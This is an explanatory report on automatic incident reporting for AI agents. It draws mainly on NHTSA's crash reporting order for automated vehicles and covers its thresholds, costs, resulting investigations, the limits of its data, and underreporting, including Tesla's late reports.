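# Automatic incident reporting by AI agents to regulators

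## What would it mean for an AI agent to report its own incidents?

Automatic incident reporting is a proposed way of supervising AI systems in which a system records its own failures and reports them to a public authority, without a person deciding each time whether to report. Some cars and fishing boats already carry equipment that does something similar. For AI, the usual model is the crash reporting order issued by NHTSA, the US road safety agency (Standing General Order 2021-01). That order is less automatic than it sounds, because it requires companies to report certain crashes of automated and driver-assisted vehicles.

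An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions through tools such as a browser, a code runner or an account. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots, which deal only with their users, and from conventional programs, which follow steps that a programmer fixed in advance. An agent can work from instructions that leave gaps, and it acts on things outside the conversation, such as a flight booking website. Its mistakes can therefore have effects beyond the conversation too. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) mentions an agent with access to its user's computer that changed the system in ways nobody intended, after which the computer was unusable.

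This invented example is closer to what most companies would use an agent for. A company wants to test a purchasing agent before trusting it with money. Its staff make a test copy of the website where the company orders supplies and tell the agent to practise there by ordering thirty office chairs. The agent instead opens the live site, where the company's saved login also works, and places the order. The supplier charges the company and ships the chairs.

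### What counts as an incident

An incident, in the sense that matters here, is an event in which an AI system's behaviour or failure directly or indirectly causes harm. The wording descends from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which wanted definitions that different legal systems could share. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, list four kinds of harm that make an event an AI incident:

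- injury or other damage to people's health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

The list is broader than it looks. Psychological harm counts as damage to health, and financial loss counts as harm to property. Misuse also counts, as do problems that arise when two or more agents interact. The thirty chairs therefore count as a small AI incident once the company loses money on them.

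Suppose instead that a clerk at the supplier finds the order odd, rings the company and cancels it before any money moves. The agent has done the same thing, but nobody has been harmed. This is a near miss, an event that could have become an incident but did not. The OECD counts near misses as AI hazards, a wider category that covers anything that could plausibly lead to an incident. Perset and Aranda include features of a system's design, training and operating context, so having one login for both the test site and the live site is arguably a hazard even before the agent does anything.

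People can learn nearly as much from a mistaken order that was cancelled as from one that was completed, because the fault is the same. But a near miss causes no loss for anyone to complain about, so a reporting system that relies on complaints will rarely record it.

Authorities could not use a report on every mistake as small as an unwanted chair, so laws set a reporting threshold, the level of harm or seriousness above which they require a report. The OECD's version is the "serious AI incident", which covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or rights, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Perset and Aranda leave it to each jurisdiction to decide what "serious" means. They also note that small incidents can accumulate into a serious one. This matters particularly for agents, because thousands of companies may run the same one. If the purchasing agent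 makes the same mistake at every company that uses it, each loss may fall below the threshold while the total far exceeds it, and no single company can see the total.

Even when an incident crosses a threshold, there is little agreement on what should happen next. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that no operational criteria exist for deciding when a detected AI incident should be escalated to other governments.

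### Recording, detecting and transmitting

People use "automatic reporting" to mean three separate jobs, and a machine may do one well and the others badly or not at all.

Reporting an incident takes three steps. The first is recording what happened, which for an agent means keeping an activity log of its inputs, outputs, reasoning text and tool actions. Then somebody or something has to detect that an event in the log was an incident. Finally, a report has to reach someone who can act on it. Telemetry is data that a system records about its own operation and automatically sends elsewhere. It covers recording and transmission, but it doesn't determine whether an event was an incident.

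Recording, detecting and reporting an incident are separate jobs, and a system can do the first two without its report reaching the right authority. In March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E driving in hands-free mode on a Philadelphia highway hit a stationary car, and two people died. The NTSB, the US board that investigates transport accidents, found in 2026 that the module controlling the airbags had kept five seconds of data from before the impact and that another module had kept a photograph of the driver. The car had also detected the crash, and according to Ford, its emergency system automatically called 911. The Pennsylvania State Police were not aware of such a call, and Ford suggested that it might have gone to a call centre in neighbouring New Jersey.

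The car had apparently phoned for help, but Ford's two telemetry programmes did not alert the company to the crash. One had captured nothing since the night before, and the other stopped 23 seconds before the impact. Ford learned of the crash only when federal investigators contacted it a month later, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Ford had built the programmes to evaluate its own systems, and the NTSB observed that they did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag going off.

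With the purchasing agent, the hard part is instead detecting the incident, because nothing broke. The pages loaded, the payment cleared and the supplier sent a polite email. Recording the incident is easy, because the log already contains the address of the live site, the click on the order button and the confirmation page. Transmitting the report is also easy, because the agent is already online.

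To detect anything, a machine needs a trigger, which is a measurable condition that makes it record or send a report. Airbag deployment is a good trigger because airbags deploy in violent crashes and hardly ever otherwise. In the chairs example, there were no error messages, so a rule that watched for them would miss the mistake. A rule that compared the site's address with the one in the instructions would catch it, but only if someone had thought to write that rule beforehand.

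A trigger differs from a threshold. The law usually defines a threshold in terms of harm, but a trigger can only use what the machine can measure, and the harm mostly happens outside what it can measure. Even cars have this problem. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's guide to its crash data, gives the example of a company that quickly learns from telemetry that an airbag has deployed but not whether anyone was injured. Similarly, the purchasing agent's log shows that an order was completed but not whether the company minded.

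*Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes 29 criteria for describing an incident, seven of them mandatory, for use in both compulsory and voluntary schemes. An agent's software could supply some of this information by itself, such as a summary of the agent's actions. It would have a harder time identifying the people affected, who may have had no contact with the agent.

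Detection can also happen outside the agent. Chan and colleagues treat incident reporting as shared infrastructure through which people, or other agents that deal with the faulty one, could report what they saw. In the invented case, the supplier's clerk is better placed than the agent to notice that something is wrong. The OECD has automated detection from news reports. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, language models sort about 1,000 AI-related news events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated matter. This method depends on journalists recording the incident first, and they would not cover one involving thirty chairs.

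### A ladder of five arrangements

Reporting schemes differ in who does each job. They can be roughly ordered, from those in which people do everything to those in which the authority receives data continuously.

1. A person writes a report after learning of an event, as company staff do under the crash reporting order.
2. A sealed recorder keeps data for someone to read afterwards, as the police did when they removed the airbag module from the Ford in Philadelphia.
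3. The machine alerts its maker, and the maker reports, as happens when a car with advanced telemetry sends crash data to a manufacturer whose staff then notify NHTSA.
4. The machine alerts the authority directly, as a car with Europe's eCall system does when its sensors detect a serious crash and it dials the emergency number 112.
5. The authority receives a continuous feed, as US fisheries enforcement staff do from the satellite units that certain commercial fishing vessels must carry.

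The eCall example fits its rung imperfectly because the call goes to an emergency centre that can send an ambulance, not to an agency that regulates cars. No example on the list is a machine reporting its own possible defect to the body that could order a recall. eCall does show that a direct alert needs to carry very little information. The European Commission's *The interoperable EU-wide eCall* describes a short message with the time, the position and the direction of travel. The Commission stresses that the device is not a black box, because it keeps only a few data points and transmits them only after a serious crash.

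In the strict sense, an automatic report is one that a machine composes and sends when a set condition is met, with no human decision in between. Only the direct alert on the fourth rung fits that definition. It is also the most demanding rung for the machine, which has to do all three jobs itself. A continuous feed requires less of the equipment. NOAA Fisheries' *What is the vessel monitoring system?* explains that a fishing vessel's unit sends the vessel's identity, the date, the time and the location, and that enforcement staff use the positions to help identify fishing activity and where it takes place. The government therefore does the detection, and the equipment on board doesn't have to determine whether the crew is breaking a rule.

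On the bottom rung, someone in accounts would puzzle over the invoice for the thirty chairs, and a manager at the deployer (the company using the agent) would decide whether to write to the authority. With a sealed recorder, an investigator would open the log only if there were a reason to, and nobody would do so over thirty chairs. An alert to the maker would go to the developer, the company that built the agent, where staff would decide whether to pass it on. A direct alert would reach the authority within seconds if a trigger fired. With a continuous feed, the authority would receive a record of everything that every purchasing agent did, nearly all of it successful purchases, and would have to find the chairs itself.

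The crash reporting order belongs on the bottom rung of this ladder, even though it concerns vehicles that are covered in sensors and sometimes drive themselves. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a user logs in with an email address and password, chooses a type of report, fills in an "interactive web form" and submits it. The deadline runs from notice, the moment the company legally counts as knowing of the crash. Notice can come from the vehicle, a customer, a lawsuit or a newspaper.

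The scheme also relies on human labor. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates the work at 19,208 hours a year. The agency dropped an earlier one-day deadline for the worst crashes partly because companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, which would hardly be a problem for a machine. The information often comes from people too. Of the 35 reports that Ford made on driver-assisted vehicles between July 2021 and December 2025, the NTSB traced 16 to the driver or the driver's representative. Only two listed telemetry as the source, and the description in one of those showed that the driver had reported the crash.

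Some manufacturers have cars that alert them to a crash almost at once, so part of the order's data comes from the third rung. The order allows this but doesn't require it. NHTSA acknowledges that a manufacturer with good telemetry may report more crashes than a rival simply because it learns of more.

### The questions that decide the matter

A single report of an agent's mistake is of little use to a regulator unless someone can connect it with the same mistake at other companies or use it to get the agent fixed. Patterns are hard to see when most cases go unreported, so the regulator needs a reasonably complete set of reports, or at least needs to understand what is missing.

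How complete the reports are depends on how well incidents can be detected. It is unclear whether software can tell a mistaken order from an intended one often enough to be useful without sending the authority too many false alarms. Software will probably do better with a fuller log, but an office agent's full log is likely to contain prices, passwords and other people's messages, so somebody has to decide who may see it.

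Companies can also structure their work to avoid reporting. If the law sets the threshold at a sum of money, a deployer can split its orders to stay below it. If the duty begins only when a company learns of an incident, a developer can choose not to collect the data that would reveal one, and the duty will then fall mostly on companies that monitor for incidents.

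## What does the US crash reporting order require, and what has its data been worth?

NHTSA issued the crash reporting order in June 2021 because it was hearing about crashes of automated vehicles late or not at all. It already collected early warnings of defects from manufacturers, but these came only quarterly and did not identify vehicles with automated systems. According to NHTSA's 2026 paperwork filing, a manufacturer had to report a death only if someone had claimed that a defect was involved. A company that operated self-driving cars but did not make them usually had to report nothing.

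### From crash to report

The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names in it and serves with a copy. There are currently 106, including carmakers such as Honda, parts makers such as Bosch and developers of self-driving software such as Aurora. For vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), which does all the driving in at least some conditions, both the companies that make the vehicles and the companies that operate them must report. These companies correspond roughly to the developer and the deployer of an AI agent. For Level 2 driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver must stay fully attentive, only manufacturers must report. Drivers and owners have no duty under the order.

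Under the text that NHTSA adopted in 2025, a company must report when four conditions hold:

1. A crash happened on a public road in the United States. The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. The company's vehicle need not have touched anything. If it brakes suddenly and the two cars behind it collide, it may have contributed to the crash, and that is enough.
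2. The system was running at some point between 30 seconds before the crash began and the end of the crash. An attempt to switch it on also counts, even if the car refused.
3. The company has notice of the crash, from any source. It makes no difference whether the company has verified the facts.
4. The crash caused one of the harms that the order lists.

The 30-second rule keeps a crash in the data when a system hands control back to the driver just before impact. NHTSA says the rule also accounts for confusion about whether the car or the driver was in control.

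The list of harms is longer for ADS than for Level 2, because an ADS drives without a human to correct it.

| What happened in the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody died or went to hospital for treatment | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| An airbag opened | Report within five days | Report within five days |
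| A vehicle needed towing, with none of the harms above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage, probably above $1,000 | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the company's vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly report | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the company's vehicle | No report | No report |

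The harm can be to anyone in the crash. If a robotaxi hits a family car and only the family car's airbag opens, the robotaxi company has five days to report. Monthly reports are due on the 15th of the month after the company gets notice of the crash.

If a robotaxi scrapes a parked van and does $600 of damage, its operator must file a monthly report because the robotaxi struck the van. The operator would not have to report the same damage if the van had reversed into the robotaxi. If a Level 2 car did $30,000 of damage to the van, its manufacturer would not have to file a report if no airbag opened and nobody went to hospital.

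If a company learns something materially new about any of nine items in a five-day report, such as the severity of the injuries or whether the system was on, it must also update the report by the 15th of the following month. It doesn't have to look for new information, so boxes first marked "unknown" can stay that way. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

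### What NHTSA cut in 2025

The order required more under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), which took effect in May 2023 and was replaced by the third amendment on 16 June 2025. NHTSA's general aim in making the changes was to reduce paperwork while keeping the kinds of report that had most helped its investigators. NHTSA's notice of 26 May 2026, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), and the paperwork filing give more specific reasons for some of the changes.

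| Subject | 2023 version | Since June 2025 | NHTSA's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths, hospital treatment and vulnerable road users | Report within one day, update within ten | Report within five days | Companies needed staff on call at all times, while NHTSA often took several days to follow up |
| Minor ADS crashes | Report all of them | Report if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or crashed alone | Many reports concerned stationary vehicles that other drivers had hit |
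| Level 2 crashes where a vehicle needs towing | Report within five days | No report unless another harm applies | General aim of concentrating on the most useful reports |
| Months without a crash | File a report confirming that there was nothing to report | File nothing | Less paperwork |
| Crashes that concern several companies | Each company reports | One company reports, unless another has different information | Duplicates added little and sometimes caused confusion |
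| Updates | Report any materially new information | Report new information on nine items | Less paperwork |

The longer deadline probably does little harm. According to the filing, most companies contact NHTSA directly as soon as they learn of a particularly noteworthy crash, before filling in the form.

Dropping tow-aways for Level 2 is harder to judge. A crash that leaves a car undriveable is fairly serious even if no airbag opens, and a manufacturer or an insurer can easily establish whether a car was towed. The rule on vulnerable road users also changed, though less visibly. The 2023 version covered crashes that *involved* one, while the current version requires that a vehicle *struck* one. A crash in which a cyclist swerves clear of a car and hits a wall may therefore no longer qualify, unless the cyclist goes to hospital.

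The changes also make counts from before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Level 2 reports could fall because fewer crashes qualify, without any improvement in safety. NHTSA kept the 30-second window partly to avoid this kind of problem, since a different window would make it hard to compare trends with earlier versions of the order.

### What it costs

The order is cheap by the standards of federal regulation. NHTSA projects 9,574 responses a year, which would take companies 19,208 hours and cost them about $2.4 million. It expects an average of 110 companies to be reporting, so the cost is about $22,000 a year for each, although a few large fleets will pay far more than the rest.

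The total consists of 3,704 first reports on Level 2 crashes, 5,425 on ADS crashes and 445 updates. NHTSA assumes each report takes two hours of work: one hour for an engineer, and 20 minutes each for an engineering manager, a lawyer and a computer systems manager. The labour costs $252.59 per report.

These figures are projections, and they look rough. NHTSA described the Level 2 figure as a high-end estimate when it first published it. In May 2026, with more months of data, the agency kept the figure and said it was consistent with the reports it was receiving under the new rules. But Rep. Kevin Mullin's office, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety Data Act*, says NHTSA recorded just over 3,000 ADS and Level 2 crashes between 2021 and mid-2025, or around 750 a year. NHTSA now projects more than 9,000 first reports a year, about twelve times as many, even though the new rules are narrower. Wider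 use of the technology would explain some of the increase, but use would have to grow very quickly to explain all of it.

The filing has smaller oddities too. It gives the drop in hours since the last approval as 30,220.5, but the old and new totals differ by only 12,111. Its notice for the form puts the time to complete and submit it at about 30 minutes, a quarter of the time used in the cost estimate. The shorter figure may leave out the work of gathering the facts. Commenters including the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, questioned the estimates, but NHTSA did not change them.

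NHTSA expects its analysts to spend 15 minutes on each of three quarters of the reports and an average of two hours on each of the rest. This initial screening alone is expected to take 6,582 hours a year and cost about $708,000. A machine that writes its own reports would save the two hours a company spends on each one, but it wouldn't reduce the time analysts spend reading them. If AI agents sent an authority a million reports a year and each took only 15 minutes to read, the reading would occupy about 120 people full time. An authority with fewer staff would need software to do most of the screening, or would have to leave most reports unread.

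### Which investigations the reports started

NHTSA calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" for safety defects. The natural test is whether the reports have led the agency to defects it would otherwise have found later or missed. In its May notice, the agency says Level 2 reports have informed "numerous" investigations, but it doesn't name any. Individual investigations are more informative, and in several of them the order was only one source of information.

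The order has been most clearly useful in investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving, which is a Level 2 system despite the name. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation into how the system copes with sun glare, fog and airborne dust. The agency's opening summary relied on four crashes that Tesla had reported under the order, one of which killed a pedestrian. A year later NHTSA opened another investigation, into traffic violations. It had six reports under the order of cars that had entered a junction on red and crashed. Drivers had also noticed the red-light problem themselves, and NHTSA had 18 complaints and a media report about it.

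The largest recall of the group, covering about two million Teslas in December 2023, came from an investigation that the order did not prompt. NHTSA opened that investigation into Tesla's older Autopilot system in August 2021, only weeks after the order began, because of eleven crashes at emergency scenes going back to January 2018.

How NHTSA learned of mistakes by Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, depended on the kind of mistake. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 with a list of 22 incidents, some from reports under the order and others from publicly available accounts. They included collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, as well as cars that appeared to disobey traffic controls. A year later, Waymo recalled 1,212 vehicles over the collisions with gates and chains. But NHTSA began investigating Waymo's behaviour around school buses in October 2025 because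 of a media report about a car that had passed a stopped bus in Atlanta. The car had not hit anything, so a report under the order could not have prompted the investigation. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 vehicles that December.

A few crash reports may be enough to start an investigation. In May 2024 NHTSA opened one into Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two crashes in which motorcyclists ran into the back of test vehicles that had braked suddenly. The order required Zoox to report both crashes, which is probably how the agency learned of them. Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to fix the braking.

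Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, is the most awkward case for the order. In October 2023, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians. It cited two crashes that injured pedestrians, both of which Cruise had to report, and two other incidents that NHTSA found in online videos. In one of the crashes, a Cruise car dragged a woman after another car knocked her into its path. That crash was already national news, and Cruise's report under the order left out the dragging. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

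The order works well for finding faults that make vehicles hit things, particularly when the individual crashes are too ordinary to attract reporters. It works badly for faults that cause trouble without an impact, which have come up often in NHTSA's recent work. According to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. In a letter of 8 July 2026, NHTSA told developers of driverless cars that it had found "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders, in which cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances (Holland & Knight, 2026). Delaying an ambulance for five minutes may do more harm than denting a van, but it won't necessarily count as a crash.

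Mullin's bill would require companies to report unplanned stoppages and their effects on first responders. NHTSA has so far declined to extend its order to incidents without a crash. In its May notice, it refused to add near misses and successful automated interventions, saying that they would increase the reporting burden. It says it considers such incidents when deciding whether to open an investigation, but it has to learn of them from other sources.

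It is hard to say how much NHTSA would have missed without the order. It would have heard about the worst crashes anyway, from the news or the companies, but it might well have missed the connection between less prominent ones, such as four crashes in poor visibility in different parts of the country. An authority could miss the connection between AI agents' small mistakes in the same way. A reporting order for agents, though, would need some substitute for the physical impact that makes a car crash easy to define.

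### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The crash reports collected under the order aren't enough to judge whether a company had too many crashes. That requires dividing the number of crashes by exposure, meaning how much the vehicles were used. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles travel, and on its data page it advises caution in comparing companies.

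Suppose a robotaxi company called Northline reports 60 crashes in a year over 30 million miles, or two per million miles. Another company, Southway, reports 12 over 3 million miles, or four per million. A newspaper that ranked them by number of reports would call Northline five times as dangerous, even though its reported crash rate was half of Southway's.

The companies may also differ in how many of their crashes they learn about. Suppose Northline's telemetry catches every crash, while Southway hears of only half. The corrected rate is

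crashes per million miles = reports ÷ (share of crashes known × millions of miles driven)

This gives 60 ÷ (1 × 30) = 2 for Northline and 12 ÷ (0.5 × 3) = 8 for Southway. Southway has four times Northline's crash rate, despite having a fifth as many reports.

| | Northline | Southway |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 60 | 12 |
| Miles driven | 30 million | 3 million |
| Reports per million miles | 2 | 4 |
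| Share of its crashes the company learns of | All | Half |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 2 | 8 |

Even the corrected figures might be unfair to Southway. If it drives in a crowded city centre while Northline keeps to wide suburban roads, human drivers would also crash more often on Southway's routes. In practice, nobody outside Southway would know that it hears of only half its crashes, and Southway might not know either.

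The detection problem is worst for Level 2 cars. Private owners drive most of them, and a manufacturer without good telemetry depends on customers to complain and to mention that the system was on. Robotaxi operators monitor their fleets closely, so their crash counts are probably more complete.

NHTSA answers that it never meant the order to produce "apples-to-apples" scorecards. Its May notice says that adding mileage would change the programme's focus and increase the burden, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is reasonable for a distinctive fault. If several cars drive into gates that a person would easily see, NHTSA can suspect a fault without knowing the mileage. The argument is less convincing for a fault that makes an ordinary kind of crash more common. Every large fleet has some rear-end collisions, and without a rate NHTSA can't easily tell which fleet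 brakes too hard. The objection about burden also seems weak, since a company that runs its own fleet already knows how far its cars have driven.

An authority that collected incidents from AI agents would face the same problem. Thirty wrong orders from one company's purchasing agent would be alarming if the agent had placed a hundred orders, but unremarkable if it had placed a million. The authority would need counts of tasks or sessions, and tasks vary in difficulty even more than roads do.

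### What researchers have done with the data

Researchers have found two ways around the missing mileage, and each has an obvious limitation.

One way to calculate crash rates is to get the mileage from the company. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) divided the crashes Waymo reported under the order by the miles its cars had driven without anyone behind the wheel, then compared the rates with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues worked for Waymo, so the study is not independent. But the order made it easier to check, since anyone can count the crashes in NHTSA's public files. An outsider could not repeat the study for a company that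 keeps its mileage private.

The other way is to compare the crashes of automated vehicles with those of human-driven ones. *A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) used records of about 2,100 crashes of vehicles with ADS or driver assistance, partly from NHTSA's data, and more than 35,000 crashes of human-driven vehicles. It matched crashes that had happened in similar circumstances to find conditions in which automated vehicles did relatively badly. In most situations, the ADS vehicles had lower estimated odds of a crash than human drivers. However, their estimated odds were 5.25 times as high as human drivers' at dawn or dusk, and nearly twice as high in turns.

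This design needs no mileage data, and academics rather than Waymo employees carried out the study. But a sample that contains only crashes is weak evidence about the overall risk of a journey. It also inherits any bias in the reporting. If robotaxi companies report every scraped bumper and human drivers call the police only after a bad collision, the two groups of crashes differ before anyone matches them. The study is better evidence about where an ADS has trouble than about how safe it is. Knowing where it has trouble may be more useful to a regulator deciding what to investigate.

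### What the public files leave out

NHTSA publishes the reports as spreadsheets and plans to update them monthly, so outsiders can examine them even when no investigation is under way. For instance, Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, identified four new Tesla reports, including one classified in the filing as a collision involving a remote operator. A total count of ADS crashes would not show that kind of failure.

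But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automated system, whether the vehicle was operating in the conditions its maker designed it for, and the narrative of the crash. These are among the most useful fields in the report. A researcher can't tell whether a software update fixed a problem without knowing the version. If the narrative is withheld, the remaining fields may show that a car was going straight and hit another vehicle, but not that it had ignored a stop sign.

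When a company doesn't know or doesn't state which kind of automation was on, it can answer "Unknown, see Narrative" on the form. NHTSA leaves those reports out of its charts. If the company has also redacted the relevant part of the narrative, an outside reader can't tell which kind it was. Companies have also sometimes labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, or the reverse, and NHTSA has been working with them to correct this.

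To protect privacy, NHTSA also removes the day of the crash and the last six characters of the vehicle's identification number, which makes it harder to match a report with a police record or a news story. To compensate, the agency gives reports of the same crash a common identifier, but warns that it may be wrong or missing if the company left out or mistyped a field. A researcher may therefore count the same crash twice. NHTSA staff can see the redacted text, so these problems matter much more to independent research than to the agency's investigations.

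Consumer Reports objects particularly to the redacted narratives. It accepts that trade secrets may need protection but argues that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA replies that federal law requires it to protect business secrets and personal data, that it has limited what companies may claim as confidential, and that it will keep reviewing what it can release.

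### Renewal, and the changes that NHTSA refused

The current version of the order runs for three years from 24 April 2025, so it will expire in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends or replaces it.

The order also depends on a separate approval. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a federal agency needs permission from the White House's budget office to collect information of this sort, and nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid approval number. The office had last approved this collection in March 2023, for three years. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), the notice of 4 March 2026 that began the renewal, described the request as an extension of a *current* approval. The notice of 26 May described it as the reinstatement of a *previous* one, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between. The May notice opened a final 30 days for comments to the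 budget office.

NHTSA has also been planning for some time to turn the order into a permanent regulation. Writing before the 2025 amendment, the law firm Honigman expected a proposal that November. It quoted NHTSA as considering whether to widen the range of reportable incidents and to require fleet sizes and miles travelled. The May 2026 notice still described the rule as planned, and it was still on the government's list of pending rules in July, according to *The On-Ramp* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Venable. If NHTSA required mileage in the final rule, it would be adopting an idea it rejected for the order in May.

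Congress could act first. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes the SELF DRIVE Act, which would replace the order with a national repository of serious ADS crashes and require manufacturers to report their mileage every quarter for at least five years. The mileage data would fix much of the exposure problem, but crash reports would arrive more slowly than they do under the order. Companies would have 30 days from a crash, or ten days from learning of it, according to PolicyRisk's summary. A separate June 2026 proposal on self-driving commercial vehicles would instead require the Department of Transportation to formalize the order's reporting (Holland & Knight, 2026). Any of these bills that hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse when the current Congress ends.

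In the meantime, NHTSA has kept the order as it is. It received 14 comments on the renewal, four of them from the same person, and most supported keeping the order for another three years. The carmakers' alliance asked for a filing deadline of five business days instead of five calendar days. NHTSA refused, pointing out that companies can file early to avoid a weekend and correct the details later. It also rejected a request to drop Level 2 systems from the order.

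Consumer Reports supported renewing the order but wanted it to go further. It cited its own January 2026 survey, in which 89% of Americans said companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents involving their self-driving vehicles. Apart from redaction, its main complaint was that companies only have to report crashes they have notice of, which lets a manufacturer avoid reporting crashes it could have detected. It proposed that any company with the technical ability to monitor its vehicles be required to identify and report incidents. NHTSA kept its definition of notice and replied that it already includes information from any source and in any form. That doesn't really answer the complaint, which was about information a company never collects.

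Some commenters asked for reports that don't rely on a company's word. *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* (Marsh, 2026), written for the company Robo Shepherd, proposed standard definitions, categories and metrics, and NHTSA lists the company among those that wanted independent verification. NHTSA considered ideas including real-time checks by a third party and tamper-evident electronic records, which would have moved the order some way towards automatic reporting. It said that requirements for new hardware or software fall outside an incident reporting scheme, and that verification would delay the reports. It wants to hear allegations while the evidence is fresh and check them itself afterwards.

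## How much goes unreported, and does automatic measurement fix it?

NHTSA relies on companies to report crashes, so the value of its data depends on how many they leave out. Researchers can't count missing reports directly, so they need a second source, such as police records, patients' charts or satellite images, that shows events the reporting system should have caught. Such checks have found large gaps in reporting on cars, drugs and air pollution. Air pollution is the most informative case because Chinese cities switched from human to automatic reporting on known dates, so economists could compare the figures from just before and just after.

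### Crashes that Tesla's telemetry missed

Tesla receives more crash data from its cars than most carmakers do, which is probably one reason it files most of the Level 2 reports under the crash reporting order. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, puts its share at about 85%, or nearly 4,000 crashes, and adds that Tesla's customers probably drive more miles with such systems on than any other carmaker's. If telemetry had solved underreporting anywhere, it should have done so at Tesla.

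NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), released when the agency closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot, concludes that Tesla doesn't learn of every Autopilot crash, "even for severe crashes". The cars mostly send crash data when they fire a small explosive charge to inflate an airbag, tighten a seat belt or lift the hood to protect a pedestrian. But airbags open in only 18% of the crashes that police record, according to NHTSA's national statistics for 2021.

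If Tesla's cars had 1,000 such crashes and the national figure applied, airbags would open in about 180. Tesla would learn of some of the others because a seat belt tightened or a driver complained, but its telemetry could easily miss most of them.

Telemetry can also miss the most violent crashes, because the car needs a mobile signal and a working antenna to send anything, and a bad enough crash can destroy the antenna. Tesla's telemetry is therefore weakest for ordinary crashes and for some of the worst. NHTSA found crashes in which Autopilot was on and the telemetry had not alerted Tesla, but it doesn't say how many. Most of the other carmakers it questioned still relied mainly on customers' claims to learn of crashes.

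A regulator that receives a report still can't always tell what happened. NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which somebody had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use, and set aside 131 as indeterminate. For the older crashes it could often draw on video and data logs, but for many of the later ones it had to rely on Tesla's written account.

### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry into "numerous" Tesla reports that arrived several months or more after the crashes. For most of them, the order in force at the time set a deadline of one or five days after Tesla learned of the crash. Tesla filed many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. It blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

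NHTSA followed up that October with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter that lists 123 possibly late reports. Its questions show how partly automatic reporting can fail inside a company. NHTSA asks about outages in database software and in the flow of data from the cars, and about communication modules that may not have worked as designed. It also understood that some of the data sources Tesla used to find reportable crashes had not been identifying them as intended. When Tesla noticed, it began reviewing the older data.

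One question is when Tesla had notice of each crash. Some reports listed their source as "Internal Data Process Review", and NHTSA wants to know when an employee first heard of each of those crashes. If crash data sits unread on a company's server for six months, the company can argue that the reporting deadline hasn't started to run. A law requiring automatic reporting would have to prevent this, perhaps by counting the deadline from when the data arrives.

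The affair also shows that a broken data feed can leave out every crash that depends on it, whereas an employee who forgets to file a report leaves out only one. From outside the company, the missing reports look like an improvement in safety. NHTSA no longer requires companies to confirm that they had nothing to report in a given month. An authority that relied on automatic reports would need a regular signal that the equipment was still working, to tell a month with nothing to report from a broken feed.

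Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to reply, and NHTSA doesn't appear to have published any finding or penalty since. But it has returned to the subject in its investigation of how Full Self-Driving performs in poor visibility. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla described limits in its internal data and labelling that kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led to underreporting for part of the period it was studying.

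According to the same document, Tesla reported a fatal crash of 28 November 2023 on 27 June 2024, seven months later. The next day, Tesla began work on an update to the software meant to detect when the cameras can't see properly. The document doesn't say when Tesla learned of the crash, so the report may have met the deadline. Even so, the agency went seven months without a report that it later used in a safety investigation.

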